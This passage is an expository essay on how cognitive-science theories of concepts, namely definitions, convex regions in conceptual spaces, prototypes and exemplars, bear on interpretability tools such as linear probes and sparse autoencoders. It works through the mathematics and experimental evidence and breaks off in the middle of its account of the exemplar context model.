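# Theories of concepts from cognitive science as targets for interpretability methods

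## Why a search for concepts needs an idea of what a concept is

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Much of it is a search for concepts, in which researchers look inside a language or image model for whatever lets it treat a robin, a penguin and the written word "sparrow" as things of one kind. Psychologists and philosophers have looked for the same thing in people for far longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts, and people rely on them to categorise, infer and remember. Scholars still disagree about what kind of object a concept is. This matters for interpretability too, because researchers cannot search a network for concepts without some guess about what form they take.

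*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can recognise across different contexts. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers the colour red, words of praise, and any concepts that a machine has but people have no word for. The things a concept applies to make up its category, so the category of the concept BIRD (written in capitals) is all birds. The definition does not specify a concept's format, meaning the kind of object it is inside a person or a model.

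### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A list of d numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Interpretability researchers assume that a token's position in this space is related to its meaning.

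A single number in the list usually doesn't stand for just one concept. Barez and colleagues recount that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list.

One way to find such a pattern is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from the activations alone. The researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input (bird or no bird, say) and fits the classifier to the labels. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the linear version as

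$$\text{logits} = Wh + b$$

where h is the activation, W is a matrix with one row for each label, and b is a list of constants. The logits are scores, and the label with the highest score wins. With two labels, this amounts to cutting activation space in two with a flat wall. If the probe does well on inputs it has not met before, the information is there, in a form that a flat cut can pick up.

A probe's result depends on which concept the researcher trains it to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers, which showed that the model represented the board linearly. Linear probes for white against black pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent, and a researcher who had tried only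 those could have concluded that it did not.

A probe also needs labels, so it can find only what somebody thought to ask about. To discover concepts without naming them in advance, researchers need an assumption about how concepts combine in an activation. By far the most common one is the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues write, in its strong version, as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

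Here h(x) is the activation for the input x, each φ<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction in activation space that stands for one concept, and α<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that concept is present in x. The activation for "small brown bird" would be a weighted sum of the SMALL, BROWN and BIRD directions. If this is right, projecting an activation onto the BIRD direction roughly measures how much BIRD it contains, and adding that direction to the activation should push the model's output towards birds.

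The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept takes this form, and the weak version is that only some do. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in two language models. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. The hypothesis has spread anyway. Lee and colleagues found 11 new papers that mentioned it by name in 2023, and 447 in 2025. They propose that anyone who invokes the hypothesis should name the model, the layer, the concept and the data, so that the claim can be shown to be false if it is.

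The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, turns the hypothesis into a search procedure. It has two parts. An encoder takes an activation h and produces a much longer list z, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. A dictionary D holds one direction for each entry of z, and multiplying the two gives back an approximation of the original activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = Dz$$

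The function σ is typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

as small as possible, on average, over a large number of activations. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, which penalises the use of many entries at once, and λ fixes how much accuracy the SAE will give up for a sparser code. Nobody supplies labels. Afterwards a researcher looks at the inputs on which a given entry is most active and tries to give it a name.

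*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE trained on DINOv2, an image model that holds 768 numbers for each patch of a picture. The SAE's dictionary had 32,000 directions, with eight active per patch, and its reconstructions captured more than 88 per cent of the variation in the activations. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in that space, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, which is close enough if few are active at a time.

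### What BIRD might be

Suppose a researcher wants to find BIRD in a model. If BIRD is a direction, a linear probe or an SAE is the right instrument. If it is a region, the researcher has to find where the region ends, and to check whether the points that lie between two birds are birds too. If BIRD is an average bird, the thing to compute is the mean activation over many birds, and then the distance of each new animal from that mean. A store of remembered birds calls for nearly the opposite treatment, because averaging would throw away the individual cases that make up the concept; here one would test whether the model's response to an unfamiliar bird depends on the particular birds most like it. And if BIRD is a list of features such as wings and eggs, one would look for each feature separately and count matches and mismatches, and the distance between two points might not matter at all.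 (Interpretability researchers also use "feature" for a structure inside the model. Psychologists mean a property of the thing itself.)

A wrong guess about format may not produce an obvious failure. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colours. The activations lay along smooth, curved, low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds. Moving an activation from Wednesday towards Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the shape affected the model's behaviour. SAEs recovered these surfaces poorly and tended to split each one among many dictionary entries, some of which responded only to a short stretch of it while others overlapped. A researcher who inspected those entries one at a time would see a collection of small detectors and could easily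 miss the surface. Reconstruction error can stay low throughout, so it would not reveal the problem.

A method's success is also weak evidence for the account of concepts behind it, because a probe can work under more than one account. Zhang and McCoy worked from a different account, in which a model binds each item to a role, such as "2 in first place". They noted that a plain sum of number concepts is the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, because both contain the same three numbers. They then used an approximation built from items and roles to construct linear probes and SAEs that performed about as well as standard ones. They compare researchers with different accounts to people in a dark room who each feel a different part of an elephant. Fel and colleagues began by treating concepts as directions, but came to favour bounded regions after studying the geometry of their own dictionary.

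### From definitions to similarity

For most of the history of philosophy, the standard view was that a concept is a definition. On this classical theory, BACHELOR consists of the simpler concepts UNMARRIED and MAN, and a thing is a bachelor if and only if both apply to it. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the theory to Socrates, who asked what all pious things share and tested each answer against counterexamples. The theory is economical because the same parts explain how people learn a concept, by assembling them, and how people apply it, by checking that each one applies.

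But hardly anyone can produce the definitions. In 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of the word "game". Chess and football have winners, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it does not win anything. Patience takes one player. Some games need skill, others luck. Wittgenstein could find no feature common to all games, only overlapping resemblances like those among members of a family. Philosophers have tried for decades to define KNOWLEDGE, with no more success. Defenders can reply that the definitions exist but are hard to state, and this is difficult to rule out.

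Psychologists had a separate objection, based on the finding that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and they are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit. A plum meets any definition of fruit as fully as an apple does, so the classical theory is consistent with these results but does not explain them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

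Later theories replaced definitions with similarity. If a plum is less like most fruit than an apple is, we would expect people to take longer to judge that a plum is a fruit. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described similarity as a principle by which people classify objects and form concepts. These theories need a way to measure how similar two things are, so psychologists turned to spatial maps.

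Multidimensional scaling takes a table of similarities between pairs of items and places the items as points in a space, usually a flat one, so that similar items are close together. *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling* (Groenen and Borg, 2013) illustrates it with a 1957 experiment on Morse code. In the experiment, 598 people who did not know the code heard pairs of the 36 signals for letters and digits and judged whether the two signals were the same. The resulting table of confusions is hard to interpret by eye. On the map that scaling produces from it, long signals lie towards one corner and short ones towards the opposite corner, and signals with more dashes are higher up. The procedure used only the data on which signals people mixed up, not the signals' lengths or numbers of dashes.

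Earlier versions of the method treated people's ratings as true measurements. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard devised a procedure that needed only the order of the ratings, meaning which pairs were more alike than others. He was looking for a law of learning. Someone who has learned to respond to one stimulus will also respond, less often, to similar ones, and Shepard wanted to see how fast the response falls off with distance in the perceiver's own space, as opposed to physical distance.

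Anyone who draws such a map treats dissimilarity as a distance, and a distance has to obey three rules, the metric axioms. Tversky states them for a distance δ between objects a, b and c:

- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0. Everything is at distance zero from itself, and nothing else is closer to it than that.
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a). The distance is the same in both directions.
- The triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c). A detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

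These requirements are weak, since even a rule that gives 0 to identical objects and 1 to any two different ones satisfies all three. Yet the Morse data seem to violate the first two. Participants judged the signals for B and D to be the same 31 per cent of the time in one order and 62 per cent in the other. They recognised a repeated A as the same signal 92 per cent of the time and a repeated B only 84 per cent, although on a map every signal is equally close to itself. Groenen and Borg explain that the scaling procedure ignores these self-comparisons, counts asymmetries as error and evens them out before it places any points. A good map is therefore not evidence that similarity is symmetric.

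### Representation and readout

Activations are points in a space, so the straight-line distance between them obeys the metric axioms. The model's similarity judgements may not obey them, because a further process, called the readout, turns the stored representation into a judgement or other output. Any judgement reflects both the representation and the readout, so we cannot tell from judgements alone whether two people, or two models, store the same thing.

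Tversky proposed that people know a great deal about any country or piece of furniture, but extract a short list of relevant features to use for a given task. For models, Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation (the step from input to activation) from its use (the step from activation to output). A probe tests only formation. The 99 per cent score on Othello pieces shows that the board can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it when choosing a move. To find that out, a researcher has to alter the activation and see whether the output changes to match. Psychologists can seldom do this with people, so they have mostly had to infer both the representation and its use from people's judgements alone.

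Cognitive science has produced more theories of concepts than anyone could currently test on a model. One popular account ties each concept to a small theory of the world. This would explain why even children say that a dog altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, but it is hard to predict how such a theory would appear in activation space. More than one account may also be right, since different kinds of structure may serve different purposes. Four proposals are specific enough to look for, and none of them treats a concept as simply a direction. Peter Gärdenfors holds that a concept is a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points, in a space whose axes are qualities such as hue or weight. In prototype theory, a concept is a single summary or best case that people compare new items with. In exemplar theories, it is the collection of individual cases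 that a person remembers. Tversky's contrast model represents objects as sets of features rather than points in a space, and their similarity rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has.

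## Concepts as convex regions over quality dimensions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors set out his theory of concepts as convex regions in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and extended it to verbs and prepositions in *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014). *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (2004) places the theory between two older ways of modelling thought. Rules that manipulate symbols do little to explain similarity, and Gärdenfors considered artificial neural networks too fine-grained for many purposes. He proposed conceptual spaces as a bridge between the two.

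### Quality dimensions and domains

A quality dimension is an axis along which people can compare things, such as temperature, weight, brightness or pitch. Each dimension has a geometry. Weight starts at zero and has no upper limit, while hue forms a circle. A few dimensions only sort things into separate classes, as a family tree of species does, but even there one can measure distance by counting steps along the branches, which puts rats closer to whales than whales are to fish. An object has a value on each dimension, which makes it a point in the space. Objects are more similar the closer their points are.

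These dimensions describe how things appear to a perceiver, and a physical description may order the same things differently. Colour is the standard example. Light is a mixture of many wavelengths, but the nervous system represents each mixture as a point in a three-dimensional space.

People are probably born with some dimensions and acquire others. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they learn to represent the two separately only at about five. Gärdenfors sees Newton's distinction between mass and weight as the same kind of step. Learning can therefore add dimensions to the space as well as regions within it.

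Psychologists call dimensions integral if something cannot have a value on one without having a value on the others. Any colour with a hue, for example, also has a brightness and a saturation. Two dimensions are separable if something can have a value on one without having a value on the other, as with hue and weight. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions.

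The distinction affects how differences add up. Psychologists usually take the distance between points a and b from a family named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski:

$$d(a,b) = \Big(\sum_i |a_i - b_i|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

With r = 2 this is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. With r = 1 it is the city-block distance, the length of a walk along a grid of streets. Two things that differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another are 5 apart by the Euclidean measure and 7 apart by the city-block one. In similarity experiments, the Euclidean distance tends to fit better when the dimensions are integral, and the city-block distance tends to fit better when they are separable. People seem to take in a difference between two colours as a whole, but to add a difference in colour to a difference in weight.

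For whole objects, this suggests a distance that is Euclidean inside each domain D and then sums across domains, with a weight w for how much each domain matters:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{D} w_D \sqrt{\sum_{i \in D} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

### Properties and the concepts built from them

A property such as RED occupies a region of a single domain. Gärdenfors's central claim, which he calls criterion P, is that the region of a natural property is convex. If x and y are any two points of the region C, then

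$$t x + (1-t) y \in C \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A region is convex if every point between two of its points also lies inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. Red is convex because anything whose colour lies between the colours of two red tomatoes is red too. Requiring concepts to be convex excludes "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green before a given date and blue after it.

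Vowels, like colours, provide an example. Two resonant frequencies, called formants, are usually enough to identify a vowel. In 1961, Fairbanks and Grubb plotted American English vowels on these two axes, using the sounds that speakers accepted as good examples and those that at least three quarters of listeners recognised. According to Gärdenfors, the examples of each vowel fill a convex region of the plane.

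The plot had logarithmic scales, and the choice of scale can change whether a region is convex. Take all pairs of positive numbers whose product is at most 9. On logarithmic axes the condition becomes log a + log b ≤ log 9, and the region is convex because it is everything on one side of a straight line. On ordinary axes the region is not convex, because it contains (1, 9) and (9, 1) but not (5, 5), the point halfway between them. So anyone who claims that a region is convex is also making a claim about which axes are right.

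A noun such as APPLE usually covers several domains. In the books, such a concept is a bundle of regions, one or more in each relevant domain, together with the weight of each domain and a record of how the regions are correlated. APPLE includes certain colours, a characteristic shape, a range of tastes from sweet to sour, and a smooth texture. The bundle includes correlations because qualities vary together, as a fruit's colour does with its ripeness.

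Few concepts have sharp edges. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, therefore let membership run from 0 to 1 and replace the region with a function C that satisfies

$$C(tx + (1-t)y) \ge C(x)^t\, C(y)^{1-t}$$

Under this rule, a point between two others is never a worse example than both of them. A bell-shaped hill with the best examples at the top satisfies the rule. The points where the hill rises above any given height form a convex region, so criterion P still holds in a graded form.

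### Why nearest prototypes give convex cells

Gärdenfors connects convex regions to prototypes in both directions. Points nearer the middle of a convex region can count as more typical members of the concept. Conversely, if people store one prototype for each category and assign every new item to the nearest prototype, then under Euclidean distance this rule always divides the space into convex cells, a pattern known as a Voronoi tessellation.

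The proof is short. Let p and q be two prototypes. A point x is at least as close to p as to q when

$$\|x-p\|^2 \le \|x-q\|^2$$

Multiplying out both sides gives

$$\|x\|^2 - 2p\cdot x + \|p\|^2 \;\le\; \|x\|^2 - 2q\cdot x + \|q\|^2$$

The squared term in x is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$2(q-p)\cdot x \;\le\; \|q\|^2 - \|p\|^2$$

Only first powers of x remain, so the boundary is flat, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The points on p's side of it form a half-space.

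Half-spaces are convex. If x and y both satisfy a·x ≤ c and a·y ≤ c, then any point between them satisfies

$$a\cdot(tx+(1-t)y) = t(a\cdot x) + (1-t)(a\cdot y) \le c$$

With more than two prototypes, p's cell consists of the points that pass this test against every other prototype, so it is the overlap of several half-spaces. The segment between any two points in the overlap stays inside each half-space, and therefore inside the overlap, so the cell is convex.

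The same algebra turns the nearest-prototype rule into a linear classifier. The prototype nearest to x is the one with the highest score p·x − ‖p‖²/2, which has the form of a linear probe with the prototypes as the rows of its weight matrix. Any linear probe divides activation space into convex cells, whatever the activations look like, so the convexity of those cells is no evidence about the shape of the concept.

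In 1989, Jean Petitot applied the construction to linguistics by mapping the consonants b, d, g, p, t and k on two axes, one for voicing and one for where in the mouth the speaker makes the sound. The cells for p and d touch, but those for b and t do not, so Petitot concluded that the contrast is much greater between b and t than between p and d.

### The case for convexity

One argument for convexity is that it helps people learn concepts from a few examples. If a learner assumes that colour concepts are convex, three examples of a colour word mark out a triangle, and every colour inside it must go by the same name. People also need to remember less if they store only the prototypes and can work out the boundaries when needed. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016), the philosopher José Hernández-Conde accepted that all this makes a conceptual space efficient to use. But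 he pointed out that the efficiency comes from the prototypes, and that someone who compares items with prototypes by a non-Euclidean distance is just as efficient but may end up with non-convex regions.

Some direct evidence suggests that convex categories are easier to learn. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) cites work by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, whose neural network learned convex colour categories more easily than non-convex ones. In *Convexity (probably) makes languages efficient*, Koshevoy and Szymanik (2025) used a graded measure of convexity that predicts how well people do in experiments with artificial languages. Unlike the argument from memory, these findings are about convexity itself.

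A second argument is about communication. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, asked how two people can agree on a meaning when their spaces differ. They used a fixed-point theorem: if a continuous process maps a closed, bounded, convex region into itself, at least one point ends up where it started. For example, a listener may understand a slightly different shade from the one a speaker means, and the reply may shift it again. By the theorem, the whole exchange leaves some shade unchanged, and the two can settle on it. However, the theorem doesn't require convexity, since it also holds for any shape that can be bent and stretched into a filled disc, such as a crescent.

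Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, derived convexity from the way signals evolve. In the model, a speaker sees a point in the space and chooses one of a few words for it. A hearer gets the word and guesses the point, and both do better the closer the guess is. The hearer's best policy is to have one fixed guess for each word, and the speaker's is to choose the word whose guess is nearest. This is the nearest-prototype rule again. Hernández-Conde objected that Jäger assumed Euclidean distance at the outset, which guaranteed that the categories would be convex. The objection seems right, but the model still gives a reason for categories to form around prototypes, even though it leaves open whether the distance is Euclidean.

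The best human evidence is from colour words. The World Color Survey collected colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers per language (Kay and Cook, *World Color Survey*). Jäger (2010), in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, first reduced these answers to a small set of features that dominate colour naming. He then tested the categories in CIELab, a three-dimensional space that represents perceived colour, and concluded that the data support convexity for all languages. This reduction removes noise, but it could also hide some real departures from convexity.

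Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, used the same survey and labelled each of its 330 colour samples with the name that speakers of each language used most often. For each category, they divided the number of samples in it by the number inside its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A category of 40 samples whose hull contains 50 would score 0.8. A category can score 1 without being convex, because it may have a gap where no sample lies. The languages scored high, as in earlier studies.

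Colour systems that no language uses can be as convex as real ones. Imel and Zaslavsky rotated each language's map of colour names around the hue circle to produce 39 artificial variants per language. Only 13 per cent of the real systems were more convex than all of their variants.

They then compared the systems on efficiency. An efficient system tells the hearer as much as possible about the colour for the number of bits it uses, which amounts to making

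$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

as small as possible. Here M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is the colour itself. The first term measures how much information the words take from the speaker's thought, the second how much they convey about the colour, and β sets the exchange rate between them. On this measure, 93 per cent of the real systems beat all their variants. The optimal systems also turned out to be mostly convex, so languages could have convex colour words simply because they have efficient ones.

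Convexity and efficiency do not guarantee each other. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems, and many were highly inefficient and looked like nothing in human language. A system can also be efficient without being convex. If a friend needs to know only whether to go straight (forwards or backwards) or turn (left or right), two words are enough, but neither category is convex, because each contains two opposite directions with the other category's directions in between. Koshevoy and Szymanik had reported that the most convex colour systems strike the best balance between simplicity and informativeness. Imel and Zaslavsky reply that Koshevoy and Szymanik's sample left out inefficient convex systems.

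Imel and Zaslavsky take these results to refute Gärdenfors's 2024 conjecture that convexity helps to make communication efficient. His older claim, that convexity is necessary for a natural concept but may not be sufficient, is still compatible with the colour data. But the data also fit a theory in which convexity plays no basic role, so they support his claim less than they first appear to. There is less evidence outside colour. Igor Douven (2016) studied a set of artificial containers and found that the ones people picked out as typical of a category mostly formed convex regions on a map built by multidimensional scaling.

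### When the cells are not convex

The Voronoi proof depends on the exponent being 2. With any other exponent, the terms in x generally don't cancel and the boundaries bend. Under city-block distance with prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the point (5, 0) is 5 from the first prototype and 7 from the second, and (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both points belong to the first. Their midpoint (3, 4) is 7 from the first and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second, and the first prototype's region is not convex.

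Gärdenfors can reply that properties belong to domains of integral dimensions, where the distance is Euclidean. Hernández-Conde noted that the fit is only approximate. In one experiment from 1972, the best exponent for integral dimensions was 1.7, which is close enough to the Euclidean value of 2 for many purposes but still produces non-convex cells. He also suspected that the argument is circular, since psychologists use a good Euclidean fit to decide which dimensions count as integral. Even if every domain were perfectly Euclidean, the convexity proof would cover properties such as RED but would not guarantee that noun concepts such as APPLE are convex, because the natural distance between whole objects adds up differences across separable domains, as city-block distance does.

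Colour may not be Euclidean either. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025) reports that a large difference between two colours looks smaller than the sum of the small steps between them, whether the steps run from green to pink, from blue to orange or from dark to light. This is not necessarily a problem for Gärdenfors's account. If perceived distance increases with Euclidean distance by the same function in every direction, each colour's nearest prototype stays the same, and so do the cells.

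Hernández-Conde's other objection applies even if the space is perfectly Euclidean. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs and very few foxes may well call an unfamiliar fox a dog if it looks a little like one, because DOG is the better-established concept. To capture this, he multiplied the distance to each prototype by a weight of 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples from which the concept was learned. The weight is 2 for a concept learned from a single example and falls towards 1 as examples accumulate.

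Put the FOX prototype at (0, 0) with a weight of 2, and the DOG prototype at (4, 0) with a weight of 1, which gives DOG twice the reach. A point (x, y) counts as a fox when twice its distance to FOX is no more than its distance to DOG:

$$4(x^2+y^2) \le (x-4)^2 + y^2$$

Because of the factor 4, the squares no longer cancel. Collecting terms gives 3x² + 8x + 3y² ≤ 16, and completing the square turns this into

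$$\left(x+\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^2 + y^2 \le \left(\tfrac{8}{3}\right)^2$$

The fox region is a disc of radius 8/3 centred at (−4/3, 0), and the dog region is everything outside it. A creature at (−5, 0) is a dog because its weighted distance is 9 to DOG and 10 to FOX. The fox prototype, at (0, 0), lies between this creature and the dog prototype, so the dog region is not convex.

The result depends on how familiarity enters the calculation. If it subtracted a fixed amount from the squared distance to DOG, the squared terms would still cancel, and the boundary would stay flat but move towards the fox. Experiments would be needed to show whether people multiply, subtract or do neither.

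Hernández-Conde also argued that prototypes alone support something weaker than convexity. A region is star-shaped if it contains every point between its centre and any of its members. A five-pointed star passes this test but is not convex, since two of its tips can have empty space between them. Suppose that an object O is nearer to prototype P than to any rival Q, and that A lies on the straight line from O to P. Then

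$$d(A,Q) \ge d(O,Q) - d(O,A) \ge d(O,P) - d(O,A) = d(A,P)$$

so A belongs to P as well. The first step is the triangle inequality, and the argument works for every exponent from 1 upwards. It does assume unweighted distances. In the fox example, the line from (−5, 0) to the dog prototype runs straight through the fox region, so weighting destroys star-shapedness too.

### Convexity as an empirical law

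Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces* (2019). In a draft, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, he argued that most of the objections show only that convexity could fail. He agreed that it could, and said that this possibility gives the theory its empirical content. He also denied that convexity rests on prototypes, since LONG and HEAVY are convex even though length and weight have no prototypes. The nearest-prototype rule and convexity might conflict in a domain with a non-Euclidean metric, and in that case he would keep convexity as the hypothesis. He knew of no psychological data that supported weighting by the number of examples.

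Hernández-Conde meant two of his cases as actual failures of convexity. One is the apple, whose shape is not convex because it has a hollow at the stalk. Gärdenfors answered that this confuses the apple's shape with the region of apple shapes. The theory predicts that any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape, and each of those shapes can have a hollow. He conceded that nobody can test this directly until someone works out the structure of the shape domain.

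The other case was swans, which are black or white but not grey. Gärdenfors replied that colour does not determine what counts as a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was like a swan in every other way, they would call it a swan, as Europeans did with the black swans of Australia. The same answer would work for apples, which can be red or green without being the orange in between. The answer is reasonable, but if a defender can drop any domain where the region has a gap, the prediction is hard to refute without an independent way to tell which domains matter to a concept.

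Better candidates for a counterexample come from language. Northern Paiute, a Native American language, uses the same terms for grandparents and grandchildren, although parents and children come between them on the family tree. Imel and Zaslavsky also mention languages that distinguish fish from all other forms of life, which puts land mammals and sea mammals in one category even though fish lie between them. Whether these cases really violate convexity depends on the choice of dimensions, and nobody has established the dimensions of kinship or of animals as firmly as those of colour. Gärdenfors named this lack of knowledge as the main obstacle to applying his theory.

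Convexity can also be too easy to satisfy. Being red, being cubic and weighing between two and three kilograms each pick out a convex region, and so does their combination, but nobody has any use for the combined concept. Nouns like DOG and RAVEN extend over many domains, so something besides convexity has to explain why their combinations of regions are natural. Correlation is a plausible candidate. A dog's shape, size and bark go together, so anyone who has noticed one of them can predict the others, whereas knowing a cube's colour doesn't help predict its weight. Gärdenfors already includes correlations in his definition of a concept, and for nouns they may explain more of what makes a concept natural than convexity does.

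### What a search for regions would have to return

If a model represented concepts as convex regions, a single direction would not be enough to describe each one, because a direction indicates which way to move for more BIRD but not where the category's boundary lies. An interpretability method would first have to find and name the quality dimensions, because a region can be convex in one set of dimensions and non-convex in another, and the model's activations may not be expressed in the right set.

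An interpretability method would then have to sort the dimensions into domains. Tull and colleagues trained a network on pictures of simple shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and position, and it learned to separate these four domains when the researchers supplied a label for each. Nobody supplies such labels for a language model, so the method would have to infer the domains from evidence about which dimensions can vary independently.

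The method would also need a metric. The theory predicts an exponent near 2 within a domain and near 1 between domains, and one could test this against the model's similarity judgements. It makes sense to look for the boundaries only after that, by moving outwards from known birds until the model stops treating the result as a bird. Even a complete set of such regions would leave out the correlations between domains, and without those BIRD would include a creature the size of a wren with the legs of an ostrich.

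## Concepts as averages or as remembered cases

A convex region determines which things belong to a concept. Prototype and exemplar theories instead start from the members and describe what people remember about them. In prototype theory, someone who has seen many birds stores a summary, such as an average bird, while in exemplar theories they store memories of the individual birds. The two kinds of theory make the same predictions for so many experiments that psychologists have spent nearly fifty years looking for ones that distinguish them.

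### Typicality and family resemblance

Both theories have to explain typicality, which Eleanor Rosch measured in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975). She collected ratings from 209 students for 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including furniture, fruit and birds, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). She explained the task using dogs: most people find a retriever more doglike than a Pekinese, even if they would rather own a Pekinese. For furniture, chairs and sofas were rated the best examples, a lamp came about halfway down the list and a telephone came last. She had already found that such ratings predicted how quickly people could confirm sentences such as "A robin is a bird".

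In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for the source of the typicality ratings. They had 400 students list the attributes of everyday things, 20 from each of six categories, with 90 seconds per item. Each attribute earned one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' points. Items with higher scores tended to be the ones people had rated as more typical, with rank correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons across the six categories.

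Correlations like these don't show which way the influence runs, so Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories from strings of letters. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, although participants saw the letters of each string in a shuffled order. A string's score is found by counting how many strings in the category contain each of its letters and adding the counts. J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. PHMQB scores 21. In categories of this kind, people made an average of 2.8 errors while learning the two highest-scoring strings and 5.5 while learning the two lowest-scoring ones. After practice, they still recognised the highest-scoring pair faster, in 560 milliseconds against 692. In a control category whose strings all had the same score, there were no reliable differences.

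The attribute lists may also explain why people expect concepts to have definitions. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and 0. Rosch and Mervis proposed that a category's name brings its most typical members to mind, and because these have a lot in common, people assume that all the members do.

None of this shows that people store an average. Rosch and Mervis wrote that they were describing the structure of categories, not modeling how people process them. Someone who remembered every vehicle they had seen, and compared each one with the rest, would give much the same ratings.

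Typicality is also different from membership. *Natural categories* (1978) reports an experiment in which 30 students decided, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. They disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. These results suggest that a category can have a blurred boundary. But typicality can also vary within a sharp boundary, since people rate robins as better birds than ostriches while insisting that an ostrich is completely a bird.

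### The prototype model

To turn the idea of a prototype into a calculation, psychologists represent the n known members of a category C as points and take their average:

$$\mu_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in C} x$$

The similarity of a new item y to the category falls exponentially with its distance d from that average, and the probability of choosing category A is A's share of the total similarity:

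$$S(y,C) = e^{-d(y,\mu_C)}, \qquad P(A\mid y) = \frac{S(y,A)^\gamma}{\sum_C S(y,C)^\gamma}$$

The exponent γ controls how deterministic the model's choice is. At γ = 0 the model picks a category at random, and as γ grows it approaches always picking the category with the nearest prototype. With Euclidean distance, this nearest-prototype rule produces the flat borders and convex cells of Gärdenfors's tessellations.

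Two findings seemed to favour prototypes. Experimenters taught people to sort distorted versions of a pattern, such as an arrangement of dots, and then showed them the undistorted original for the first time. People sorted it about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they had trained on. After several days, their performance had dropped much more on the trained patterns than on the original. The natural explanation was that they had worked out the average and remembered it longer than the individual patterns.

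### The context model and its generalisation

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that stored cases could explain both findings. The original pattern resembles all the distorted ones, so seeing it would bring many of them to mind at once, even if the learner had never computed an average. In their context model, the evidence that a new item belongs to category A is its summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to all stored cases.

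They defined the similarity of two items as a product of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each dimension on which the items differ. A mannequin resembles a person in shape, size and clothing, yet nobody mistakes it for one. If the number for being alive is close to zero, so is the whole product. A model that added up the matches would have trouble telling the mannequin from a person.

Multiplication also makes one close match worth more than two moderate ones. Let every mismatched dimension contribute the same number s. An item that differs from one stored case on one dimension and from another on three has a total similarity of s + s³. An item that differs from both on two dimensions has 2s². The difference is

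$$s + s^3 - 2s^2 = s(1-s)^2$$

which is positive whenever s lies strictly between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5 the totals are 0.625 and 0.5. An average is blind to this, because it keeps no record of which features occurred together.

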